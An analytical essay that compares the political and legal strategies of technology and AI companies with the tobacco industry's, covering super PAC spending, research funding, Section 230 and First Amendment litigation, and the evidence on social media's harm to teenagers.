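The platforms did much better in California. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reported that legislative races there could decide the future of AI and data centre rules. California Leads, a committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Together they accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races.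 At least nine Democrats with business backing won, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).

One of them was Mark Pulido, who ran for a seat covering parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties. The labour leader Ada Briceño had the state party's endorsement and was well ahead of him in internal polls in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido before the June primary, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño lost, and told Wolffe that the money had decided the race. Losing candidates have a reason to blame their opponents' spending, and a campaign's own polls are often flattering, but the change in the race is large enough to make her claim plausible.

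Tech-funded groups in California mostly won by boosting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. Voters there were often choosing between two Democrats. Because they couldn't rely on party labels and may have known little about either candidate, advertising probably mattered more than in a Senate race.

Unions, charities and billionaires of every opinion fund election advertising in the United States, so the method isn't specific to industries under threat. Hiding who pays for it is a separate issue. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. The network didn't respond to Sledge's request for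 comment. Its main donors are publicly known, so it conceals much less than the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association did.

### Paying for university research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the most direct comparison between tobacco and technology companies' funding of research. It is named after Project Whitecoat, a secret Philip Morris effort to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the 267 professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants, awards, fellowships or jobs from 14 large technology companies.

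Of the 149 professors whose funding sources were known, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from these companies. Among the 33 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015, 19 (58%) had. Counting fellowships and past jobs as well, 32 of 33 had some financial tie. Many other professors published too little about their funding to classify. If none of the 16 ethics researchers with unknown funding had taken company money, the 58% would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%.

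These figures aren't evidence that the companies singled out ethics researchers. Of the professors who worked on any kind of AI, 48 of 83 had received company grants or awards, which is also 58%. The companies were funding the field they hired from. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, so the share of professors with company funding is probably lower elsewhere.

Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at opinion articles in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI. Of 17 articles, 10 had at least one author with past or present financial ties to the companies. They checked annual meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in computing, and found company sponsors at every one. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove technology companies meant to influence academics, since cigarette companies' reasons for funding research had come out only through lawsuits.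 They argued that money changes research even when nobody intends it to, because professors who need grants choose questions that funders like.

That is plausible, and it is less serious than what the tobacco files revealed. Cigarette companies let lawyers choose research projects and steered money away from studies of the effects of smoking. The nearest technology examples involve particular people and papers. Google's own scientists received instructions, later leaked, to "strike a positive tone" in their research. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Google itself has argued that such funding matters, dismissing the work of Campaign for Accountability, a critical group, because Google's rival Oracle funded the work.

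### Asking for regulation

Technology executives have asked for regulation, as Philip Morris did after 2000. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that platforms keep Section 230 protection only if they had systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, but its smaller rivals would have had to build them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

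The standard economic explanation for such requests is George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. By this theory, a licence costs OpenAI little and stops a start-up from catching up. The opposing view is that technology firms rarely lobby for rules that shut out rivals, and mostly want fewer or weaker ones. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too much over others. Most of the spending since then supports the second view, because Leading the Future paid to defeat the legislator who wrote an AI law.

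The rules that have advanced furthest do little to keep new competitors out. The FRONTIER Act's requirements depend on the size of the developer, and its sponsors say they target the largest companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up would avoid most of the cost until it grew. California's AI safety law, which Anthropic endorsed in September 2025, also puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic would have to follow such rules itself, but it may gain a reputation for safety, as Philip Morris hoped to gain one for responsibility, or it may expect to spend less on compliance than its rivals because it already does much of what the rules require.

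Companies more often ask for rules that move a cost to another large company. Meta has supported state laws that make app stores check users' ages, which would give that job to Apple and Google, and has helped fund a child-safety group that campaigns for these laws. Utah and Texas passed such laws in 2025. Under its 2026 settlement, Meta also pays less and faces looser limits unless YouTube and TikTok accept equivalent terms. Both arrangements could change who pays for protecting teenagers, but neither shuts out a rival.

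Voluntary promises are a closer match to the tobacco record. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A mild agreement went ahead while binding rules stalled, as happened with cigarette advertising codes. But nothing in these events shows that the companies signed the accord to stop the bills, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models that month, at some sacrifice to itself.

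### Two attempts to map industry influence

Birhane and colleagues tried to catalogue how AI companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and combined what they found with earlier research on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They produced a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, use of market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then applied the list to 100 news articles.

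The first set of articles was a random sample of 25 from 100 that the experts had collected. For the second, the researchers searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept only the Reuters articles, used the titles to narrow these to 181 relevant ones, and sampled 75. Two people separately read every article in both sets and recorded which mechanisms it described.

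The articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common. Disregard for existing laws appeared in 17 articles, and self-serving interpretations of the law in 14. Nearly half of the articles included an argument that justified the industry's position, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Attempts to shape debate usually appeared alongside another mechanism, so public argument and private pressure seem to go together.

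The total of 249 needs careful interpretation because the list includes both bribery and "playing victim", which means complaining in public about unfair rules. Such complaints don't show that a company has captured a regulator. Evasion of the law is also weak evidence of regulatory capture, since news agencies often report a violation because a regulator has acted against it. For example, the Commission fined Meta for offering Europeans a choice between paying and being tracked, the kind of practice that the researchers counted as misinterpreting the law.

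The results also depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Experts who follow corporate influence share articles about lobbying, while a news agency covering a summit mostly reports what people announced there, so neither lobbying figure measures how often lobbying happens.

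The two readers also often disagreed at first. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, shared at least one in another 44, and shared none in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they still disagreed on. For example, one reader had counted a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence company as economic pressure on a government. The final labels are more reliable than the first ones, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total.

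Birhane and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that their study doesn't measure how far capture has gone or whether any mechanism changed a rule. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but a count of news reports can't support a conclusion that strong. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators.

Before the AI super PACs existed, Wei and colleagues asked their 17 experts how industry influenced American AI policy and counted how many mentioned each channel.

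| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status, which makes officials defer to industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The counts reflect what 17 well-informed people had noticed or feared in 2024. They don't measure how strong each channel was, and the sample is too small for the difference between 10 and 7 to mean much. Both studies still suggest that much of the industry's influence comes from shaping what officials think the problem is, which may be harder to detect than a donation. Election spending isn't listed by name among the experts' six most common answers, but two years later it had become the industry's best-known method, so lists like this go out of date quickly.

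### Is there a playbook at all?

Snowdon (2025) argues in *The Corporate Playbook* that most of this research has a basic flaw. Snowdon works at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank that has received money from cigarette companies. The paper criticises public health studies of tobacco, alcohol, food and gambling companies. It doesn't discuss the research on AI, but the same objections apply to that research.

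The first objection is that the studies have no comparison group. A 2023 review by Ulucanlar and colleagues listed 35 papers on the politics of "unhealthy" industries, and Snowdon found that none of them compared those industries with harmless ones. Researchers found most of the same methods among makers of baby formula and medicines, and Snowdon concludes that any industry would behave this way under similar pressure. The studies of technology companies have the same gap. Birhane and colleagues looked only at AI and technology companies, Wei and colleagues asked only about the AI industry, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not check how many of the same professors had taken money from charities or the army.

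Snowdon's second objection is that campaigners use the same methods. The best example comes from staff at the charity ASH, who described their own campaign for England's 2007 ban on smoking in public places. They lobbied members of Parliament, commissioned research within months to answer a minister's doubts, built a coalition with doctors and trade unions, and set out to split pubs and restaurants from the tobacco industry. They also warned employers that their staff might sue. By Snowdon's count, they used five of the six methods in a standard list of tobacco tactics. Matthes and colleagues, who reviewed health campaigners' tactics in 2023, conceded that each tactic resembled one or two of the industry's.

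Snowdon also points out that a list of methods can't predict who will win, and the 2026 elections support this. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, while Meta and Google won in California with the same kind of committee. The types of contest and public opinion explain these results better than the method does.

The AI industry allows a rough version of the comparison Snowdon asks for, because companies have funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, which wants more regulation, used the same kind of committee as Leading the Future, with one arm for each party, and outspent it in the New York primary. So an AI super PAC is weak evidence that its donors are behaving like cigarette companies. Public First is an imperfect comparison because much of its support comes from Anthropic, which has its own commercial interests. But the Guardrails Alliance, which describes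 itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, also spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate in North Carolina.

Defenders of the research can fairly reply that using the same method doesn't make two campaigns equivalent. ASH lobbied openly for a smoking ban, whereas the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association hid its tobacco backing. Legislators can allow for a group's interests when they know what those interests are. Snowdon partly accepts this, writing that the tobacco scandal was that executives suppressed evidence, not that they sued or argued in public.

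Another reply is that an ordinary method can still be harmful when one side has far more money. In California, two card clubs spent $500,000 to support Ada Briceño, while the other side spent $9.2 million. But this is a reason to limit everyone's election spending, and it doesn't depend on any resemblance to the tobacco industry.

Technology companies should therefore be judged mainly on what they concealed, and the evidence of concealment is mixed. In 2018 Definers, a public relations firm working for Facebook, urged journalists to look into links between Facebook's critics and the financier George Soros. Facebook also provided initial funding for the American Edge Project, which presented itself as a coalition and warned that new technology laws would weaken the United States. Both efforts resemble the tobacco industry's front groups, on a smaller scale. The most serious allegation, made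 by the states and disputed by Meta, is that the company withheld from parents its own findings of harm to teenagers. Nothing as strong has emerged about political work by Apple, Amazon or Microsoft, but much less of their internal material on such questions is public.

The table separates methods that almost any organised group uses from those that are better evidence of a tobacco-style response.

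| Method | Technology and AI companies | Their opponents | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open lobbying | All the large ones | Yes | Ordinary politics |
| Election spending | Meta, Google, donors from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, usually with less money | Ordinary in kind, unusual in scale |
| Moving decisions to another level of government | Towards Washington | Towards towns and states | Ordinary, but a ban on stricter rules serves mainly those who want weak ones |
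| Funding research | Most large companies | Charities do it too | Ordinary if the funder is named and doesn't control the results |
| Hidden funding of groups or papers | Documented cases at Facebook and Google | Little evidence | Closely resembles tobacco |
| Withholding findings about harm | Alleged against Meta | Rarely hold such data | Closest to tobacco, if proved |
| Withdrawing a service | Meta, in Australia and Canada | Not available to them | Distinctive, but not from tobacco |

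Withdrawing a product to resist regulation has no tobacco equivalent, because a government trying to reduce smoking would have welcomed the withdrawal of cigarettes. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to resist a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored news about a week later, when the government agreed to amend the law. Facebook's parent company, Meta, blocked news in Canada in August 2023, but the government there didn't give way. Google had also threatened to remove news links in Canada, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year.

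## Which differences between cigarettes and platforms change the comparison?

Cigarette companies once had a version of most of the advantages that people often cite when they reject the comparison between tobacco and platforms. These people argue that nobody has proved social media harmful, that platforms do a lot of good, that the law protects them, that users pay nothing, and that governments need the companies. Facebook, for example, could put pressure on Australia by blocking news because Australians used it for news. Each of these advantages affects how well diversification, settlement or political influence can work.

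### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Cigarettes still kill about 480,000 Americans a year, according to an FDA figure quoted by Axios. Studies have repeatedly found that the more people smoke, the more likely they are to die of it. PPC Land argues that screen time has no such clear relation with illness, and that the evidence on adolescents is correlational and disputed.

Recent studies mostly find a small association between social media use and poor mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 Melbourne students, who reported their daily use each year from the age of 12 to 18. High depressive symptoms a year later were more common among students who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour, by 6.3 in every 100 students (margin of error 2.7 to 9.9). The estimated risks were greatest at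 12 and 13. Because the study measured symptoms a year after use, depression is less likely to have caused the use, but an unhappy home could still cause both.

Reviews that combine many studies have the same difficulty. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders in Adolescents* pooled 24 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2, so social media exposure statistically accounts for about 5% of the differences in young people's mental health. Results varied so much across the studies that the review urged caution about the average. Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, covered 59 studies with 547,697 participants and found no significant difference by region or gender, although people often assume that girls suffer more. *Time Out*, a review of 84 studies that measured something other than hours of use, found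 that 61 had recorded social media use and mental health at the same time, so those studies can't show which came first.

In experiments, researchers deal with this problem by deciding who stops using a platform. Before the 2020 US election, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, working with Meta, paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move an average person from 50th to about 48th place in a group of 100 ranked from happiest to unhappiest. But the participants were adults, and their friends stayed online, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen in a school where everyone stops at once.

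Cigarette companies also said that correlation did not prove cause. Ronald Fisher, a statistician whom British tobacco companies paid as a consultant, suggested that some genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that if smokers die of lung cancer nine times as often as nonsmokers, a gene that explains the whole gap must be at least nine times as common among smokers, but nobody could find such a gene.

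The same arithmetic gives a much weaker case against the platforms. Suppose that 25 in 100 light users in Melbourne had high depressive symptoms, and about 31 in 100 heavy users did. A family problem only a quarter more common among heavy users could then explain the gap, if its effect on mood were strong enough. Doubt about social media is therefore more reasonable today than doubt about cigarettes was in 1959. But even a small effect, if it is real, could harm many people, because about 95% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 use social media, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (6th Cir. 2026), a federal appeals court ruling on an Ohio law. The Melbourne estimate would mean 63,000 more people with high depressive symptoms for every million heavy users.

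Platforms can also prolong doubt about whether they cause harm in a way that cigarette companies couldn't. Epidemiologists could count smokers' deaths without data from Philip Morris, but the best data on what teenagers see and do online belongs to the platforms. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* (Zenone, Kenworthy and Maani, 2022) describes how Meta chooses which researchers get access and withholds key measures from them. In July 2021, Facebook removed the accounts of researchers who were collecting data on its political advertisements without its permission.

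Doubt about the harm should help platforms politically, because they can honestly argue that the evidence is uncertain, while cigarette companies had to manufacture that uncertainty. It has not helped much so far, as at least a dozen states passed laws restricting minors' access between 2023 and mid-2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now*. Platforms also still face pressure to settle, because a claim that a company deceived parents depends more on what the company knew and said than on the average effect on teenagers.

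### Do the benefits rule out a tobacco-style decline?

Platforms have uses that cigarettes lack, such as keeping friends in touch, teaching, and helping small shops find customers. AI systems write software and help with research. Health officials want every smoker to quit, but few people want adults to give up platforms or AI.

A platform's popularity still overstates its benefit to users. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that American college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed. The same students would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. Many of them evidently used TikTok because others did. Most smokers also said they wanted to quit, but they kept buying cigarettes mainly because of nicotine.

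Governments are already trying something close to abolition for children. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025, and Britain's ban is due to take effect in spring 2027, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. Tobacco policy is similar, because governments restricted children's access to cigarettes but never banned them for adults. A 2023 study cited by the Sixth Circuit estimated that six platforms earned $11 billion a year in advertising revenue from Americans under 18. These users brought in 30% to 40% of advertising revenue at Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, so a ban would greatly reduce those companies' revenue, but adults would keep using the platforms.

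Platforms' benefits to users weaken the parallel with tobacco companies' diversification. Cigarette companies bought food businesses partly to replace customers they expected to lose, but Meta and Google are not losing adult users. The benefits also make settlement easier, because a company can agree to change a feature and keep the service. Cigarette companies also tried to offer a safer product, but the results were bad. The FTC measured tar with a smoking machine, so the companies put tiny holes in the filters to dilute the smoke the machine drew. Smokers covered the holes with their lips and fingers and inhaled more deeply. PPC Land sees a similar gap between measured and actual exposure in Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers, which does not count videos of 22 minutes or more.

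### Does Section 230 still protect the platforms?

The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) that a company invoking Section 230, the shield against liability for users' posts, must show that it runs an interactive service, that the claim treats it as "the publisher or speaker" of some information, and that another person supplied that information.

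Most of the dispute is about what counts as treating a company as a publisher. Meta says that publishing includes deciding how, when and to whom to show posts, which would cover almost every feature of Instagram. The highest court in Massachusetts rejected this in April 2026. *Massachusetts High Court* (Volokh, 2026) reproduces its reasoning, which turns on whether the harm comes from what the posts contain. The court found that the state could sue over infinite scroll and autoplay because they keep a child on the app whatever the posts are about. Meta objected that these features can't addict anyone without posts to show. The court replied that even if a feature needs content to work, the content may not be what causes the harm.

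That distinction works well for autoplay and less well for a recommendation system, which may do harm by picking upsetting posts. Eric Goldman, a law professor, argued in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the ruling severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts and perhaps eliminates it. Many other courts read Section 230 more broadly, according to Crowell & Moring. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who is hearing the federal cases, found that Section 230 barred some design claims but let most of the lawsuits go ahead.

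Meta and TikTok appealed against those rulings before trial. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, dismissed the appeals because Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give a company the right to avoid a trial (*People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms*, FindLaw). About 2,400 federal lawsuits could therefore continue, and about 3,300 more are in California's state courts (*Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims*, Claims Journal, 2026). The digital rights group EFF objected that in 2008 the full Ninth Circuit had said Section 230 must spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles".

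This ruling makes settlement more attractive to platforms. Even a company that would win on Section 230 must first hand over its files, let its executives testify and risk a verdict. Meta settled with the states 16 days after the ruling, although it had already been negotiating for two years. The companies may still win later. *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* (Varona, 2026) reports that in June Meta asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the $6 million verdict, arguing that the young woman was addicted to other people's content and not to its platform.

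The 1969 federal law on cigarette warnings also protected cigarette companies from some lawsuits, but it still let smokers bring some deception claims. Similarly, Section 230 did not block Massachusetts's deception claim against Meta, because that claim concerns Meta's own statements about safety. Both laws protected the companies less than the companies said, so Section 230 weakens the tobacco comparison less than it first appears to.

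### How far does the First Amendment protect them?

Platforms can raise a free-speech objection to almost any limit on their use. A law that keeps a 15-year-old off Instagram, for example, limits what the teenager can read and say. Cigarette companies could use that argument only for advertising and packaging, because a measure such as a ban on cigarette vending machines restricts nobody's speech.

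NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, has made this argument all over the country. NetChoice (2025) lists ten new lawsuits that year and permanent court orders against laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana that required age checks or parental consent. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's limits on children's access (Law360, *NetChoice v. Jason S. Miyares*), and in April another judge blocked a second Arkansas age-verification law (Law360, *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*).

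Appeals courts have been less sympathetic to the platforms than trial judges were. In March the Ninth Circuit largely lifted an order blocking California's design rules for services that children use, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) reported. In June the Sixth Circuit reversed NetChoice's victory in Ohio. The Eleventh Circuit upheld Georgia's parental-consent law against NetChoice on 15 October, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). That month it also found Florida's social media restrictions likely constitutional, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

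NetChoice has had some success on appeal. In July the Fifth Circuit held that Section 230 overrode a Texas rule requiring platforms to monitor and filter what minors can see, according to *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (Mealey's, 2026). In August an appeals court revived NetChoice's challenge to Tennessee's parental-consent law, according to *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (MediaPost, 2026).

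Some of the states' victories are narrower than they look. NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law rather than its application to one company. It must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In Georgia it did not give the court a full list of the members that the law covered. A single platform could still bring better evidence and challenge how Georgia applies the law to its own service.

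The Ohio case went further into the merits. The state's law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 opens an account, with fines of up to $10,000 a day. Judge Eric Clay accepted that much of the evidence of harm showed only correlation, but thought the law was narrow enough to pass the strictest constitutional test. He also quoted Tim Kendall's testimony about "Big Tobacco's playbook" as evidence that platforms meant to hold children's attention, so the tobacco comparison is now used as an argument in court.

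Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objected that the Supreme Court had demanded a "direct causal link" when it struck down California's limits on violent video games. The research on teenagers and social media probably doesn't meet that standard. Judge Clay, who voted to uphold Ohio's law, reasoned that the state was regulating the effects of using social media, whatever the subject matter of the content. One of the other two judges joined Clay only in the result, and the other dissented.

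NetChoice is preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). The justices have given mixed signals. In 2025 they temporarily let Mississippi enforce its law, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. In July 2026 they let Texas require parental consent for most app downloads while lawsuits continue, according to NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026).

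The First Amendment strengthens platforms' political influence more than it strengthens their other strategies, because a company that loses in a legislature can often delay the law in court. If the Supreme Court sides with Ohio, states will have less need to obtain limits like Ohio's through settlements, and the platforms' position will look more like that of the cigarette companies.

### Who pays when the service is free?

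Cigarette companies recovered more than the cost of the 1998 settlement from smokers. Instagram's users pay nothing, so Meta would have to recover its costs from advertisers. Platforms have tried to do this with taxes on digital services. Since 2020, Britain has taxed large platforms 2% of the revenue they earn from British users. Google responded by adding 2% to British advertisers' bills, and Amazon raised its fees to British sellers by 2%.

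When a platform adds a tax to its customers' bills, who bears the cost depends on how the platform sets its prices. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser who thinks a click is worth £1 can bid 98p, pay the 2% fee, and spend about £1 as before. If every advertiser does this, Google bears the tax. Amazon sets its sellers' fees directly, and sellers who depend on its store have to absorb them or raise their prices, so shoppers may bear part of the cost. Maryland barred platforms from naming its advertising tax as the reason for higher prices, which suggests its legislature expected them to pass the tax on. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the ban violated free speech, according to NetChoice.

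The form of a settlement also matters. No platform settlement has yet based a company's payments on how much it sells, so the table shows what economic reasoning predicts.

| Product | Who pays for it | Who would bear a fixed payment | Who would bear a payment that rises with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Smokers | Shareholders | Smokers |
| Instagram, YouTube, Google Search | Advertisers | Shareholders | Mostly shareholders, some advertisers |
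| Amazon's store | Sellers and shoppers | Shareholders | Mostly sellers and shoppers |
| Cloud computing | Business customers | Shareholders | Customers, if rivals face the same charge |

Limits on teenagers' time could still raise advertising prices. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube all have to show teenagers fewer advertisements, advertisers will compete for less space. If the limits cut the number of advertisements by 20% and the price of each rose by 10%, the platforms would lose 12% of their revenue from teenagers instead of 20%, and advertisers would bear some of the cost. This is the closest a free service comes to the cigarette companies' joint price rise, and it depends on rivals accepting the same limits.

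Price is the difference that most weakens settlement as a strategy for platforms. A cigarette company could promise billions and keep its profits by charging smokers more. Platforms are mostly free to users, so the money would come mostly from shareholders, which gives a platform more reason to fight and to insist on a small sum. A platform settlement would also be fairer, because the people who were harmed wouldn't pay for it.

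### Are platforms too important to restrain?

Platforms carry political debate and can use their own services to campaign against regulation. SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* describes how Google did this against a Brazilian bill on false information, including through alerts in YouTube creators' dashboards urging them to oppose it. SOMO credits the campaign with getting a vote cancelled, though the bill also had powerful opponents in Congress. Cigarette companies could only buy space in other people's media. Even that had some effect, since Kenneth Warner and colleagues found in 1992 that magazines with cigarette advertising were less likely to write about the dangers of smoking.

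The US government also helps platforms abroad. President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Cigarette companies had this kind of support too, although SOMO treats it as a new level of corporate influence. In the 1980s, American trade officials threatened Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with sanctions unless they opened their markets to American cigarettes. At home, tobacco farmers had federal price support until 2004, and the army put cigarettes in soldiers' rations until 1975.

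Competition with China has no real equivalent in tobacco history. In April 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing, which suggested answering a question about breaking up Facebook by saying that it would strengthen Chinese companies. According to SOMO, technology companies now tell governments that they are in a race to win on AI and must avoid delay. This argument has some force against rules that would slow the most advanced research, but much less against rules on teenagers' notifications, which don't affect who builds the best AI. China itself has limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week since 2021 and still competes in AI.

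National security can also count against a platform, even a popular one. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 despite TikTok's free-speech objections.

Government contracts may help American platforms more than talk of a race does. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Officials who rely on a company's computers have a reason to want it healthy. The platforms built their cloud businesses for other reasons, but those businesses bring them the kind of political allies that cigarette companies gained from their food businesses. Even so, the Justice Department kept asking a judge to make Google sell Chrome while the Pentagon was a Google customer.
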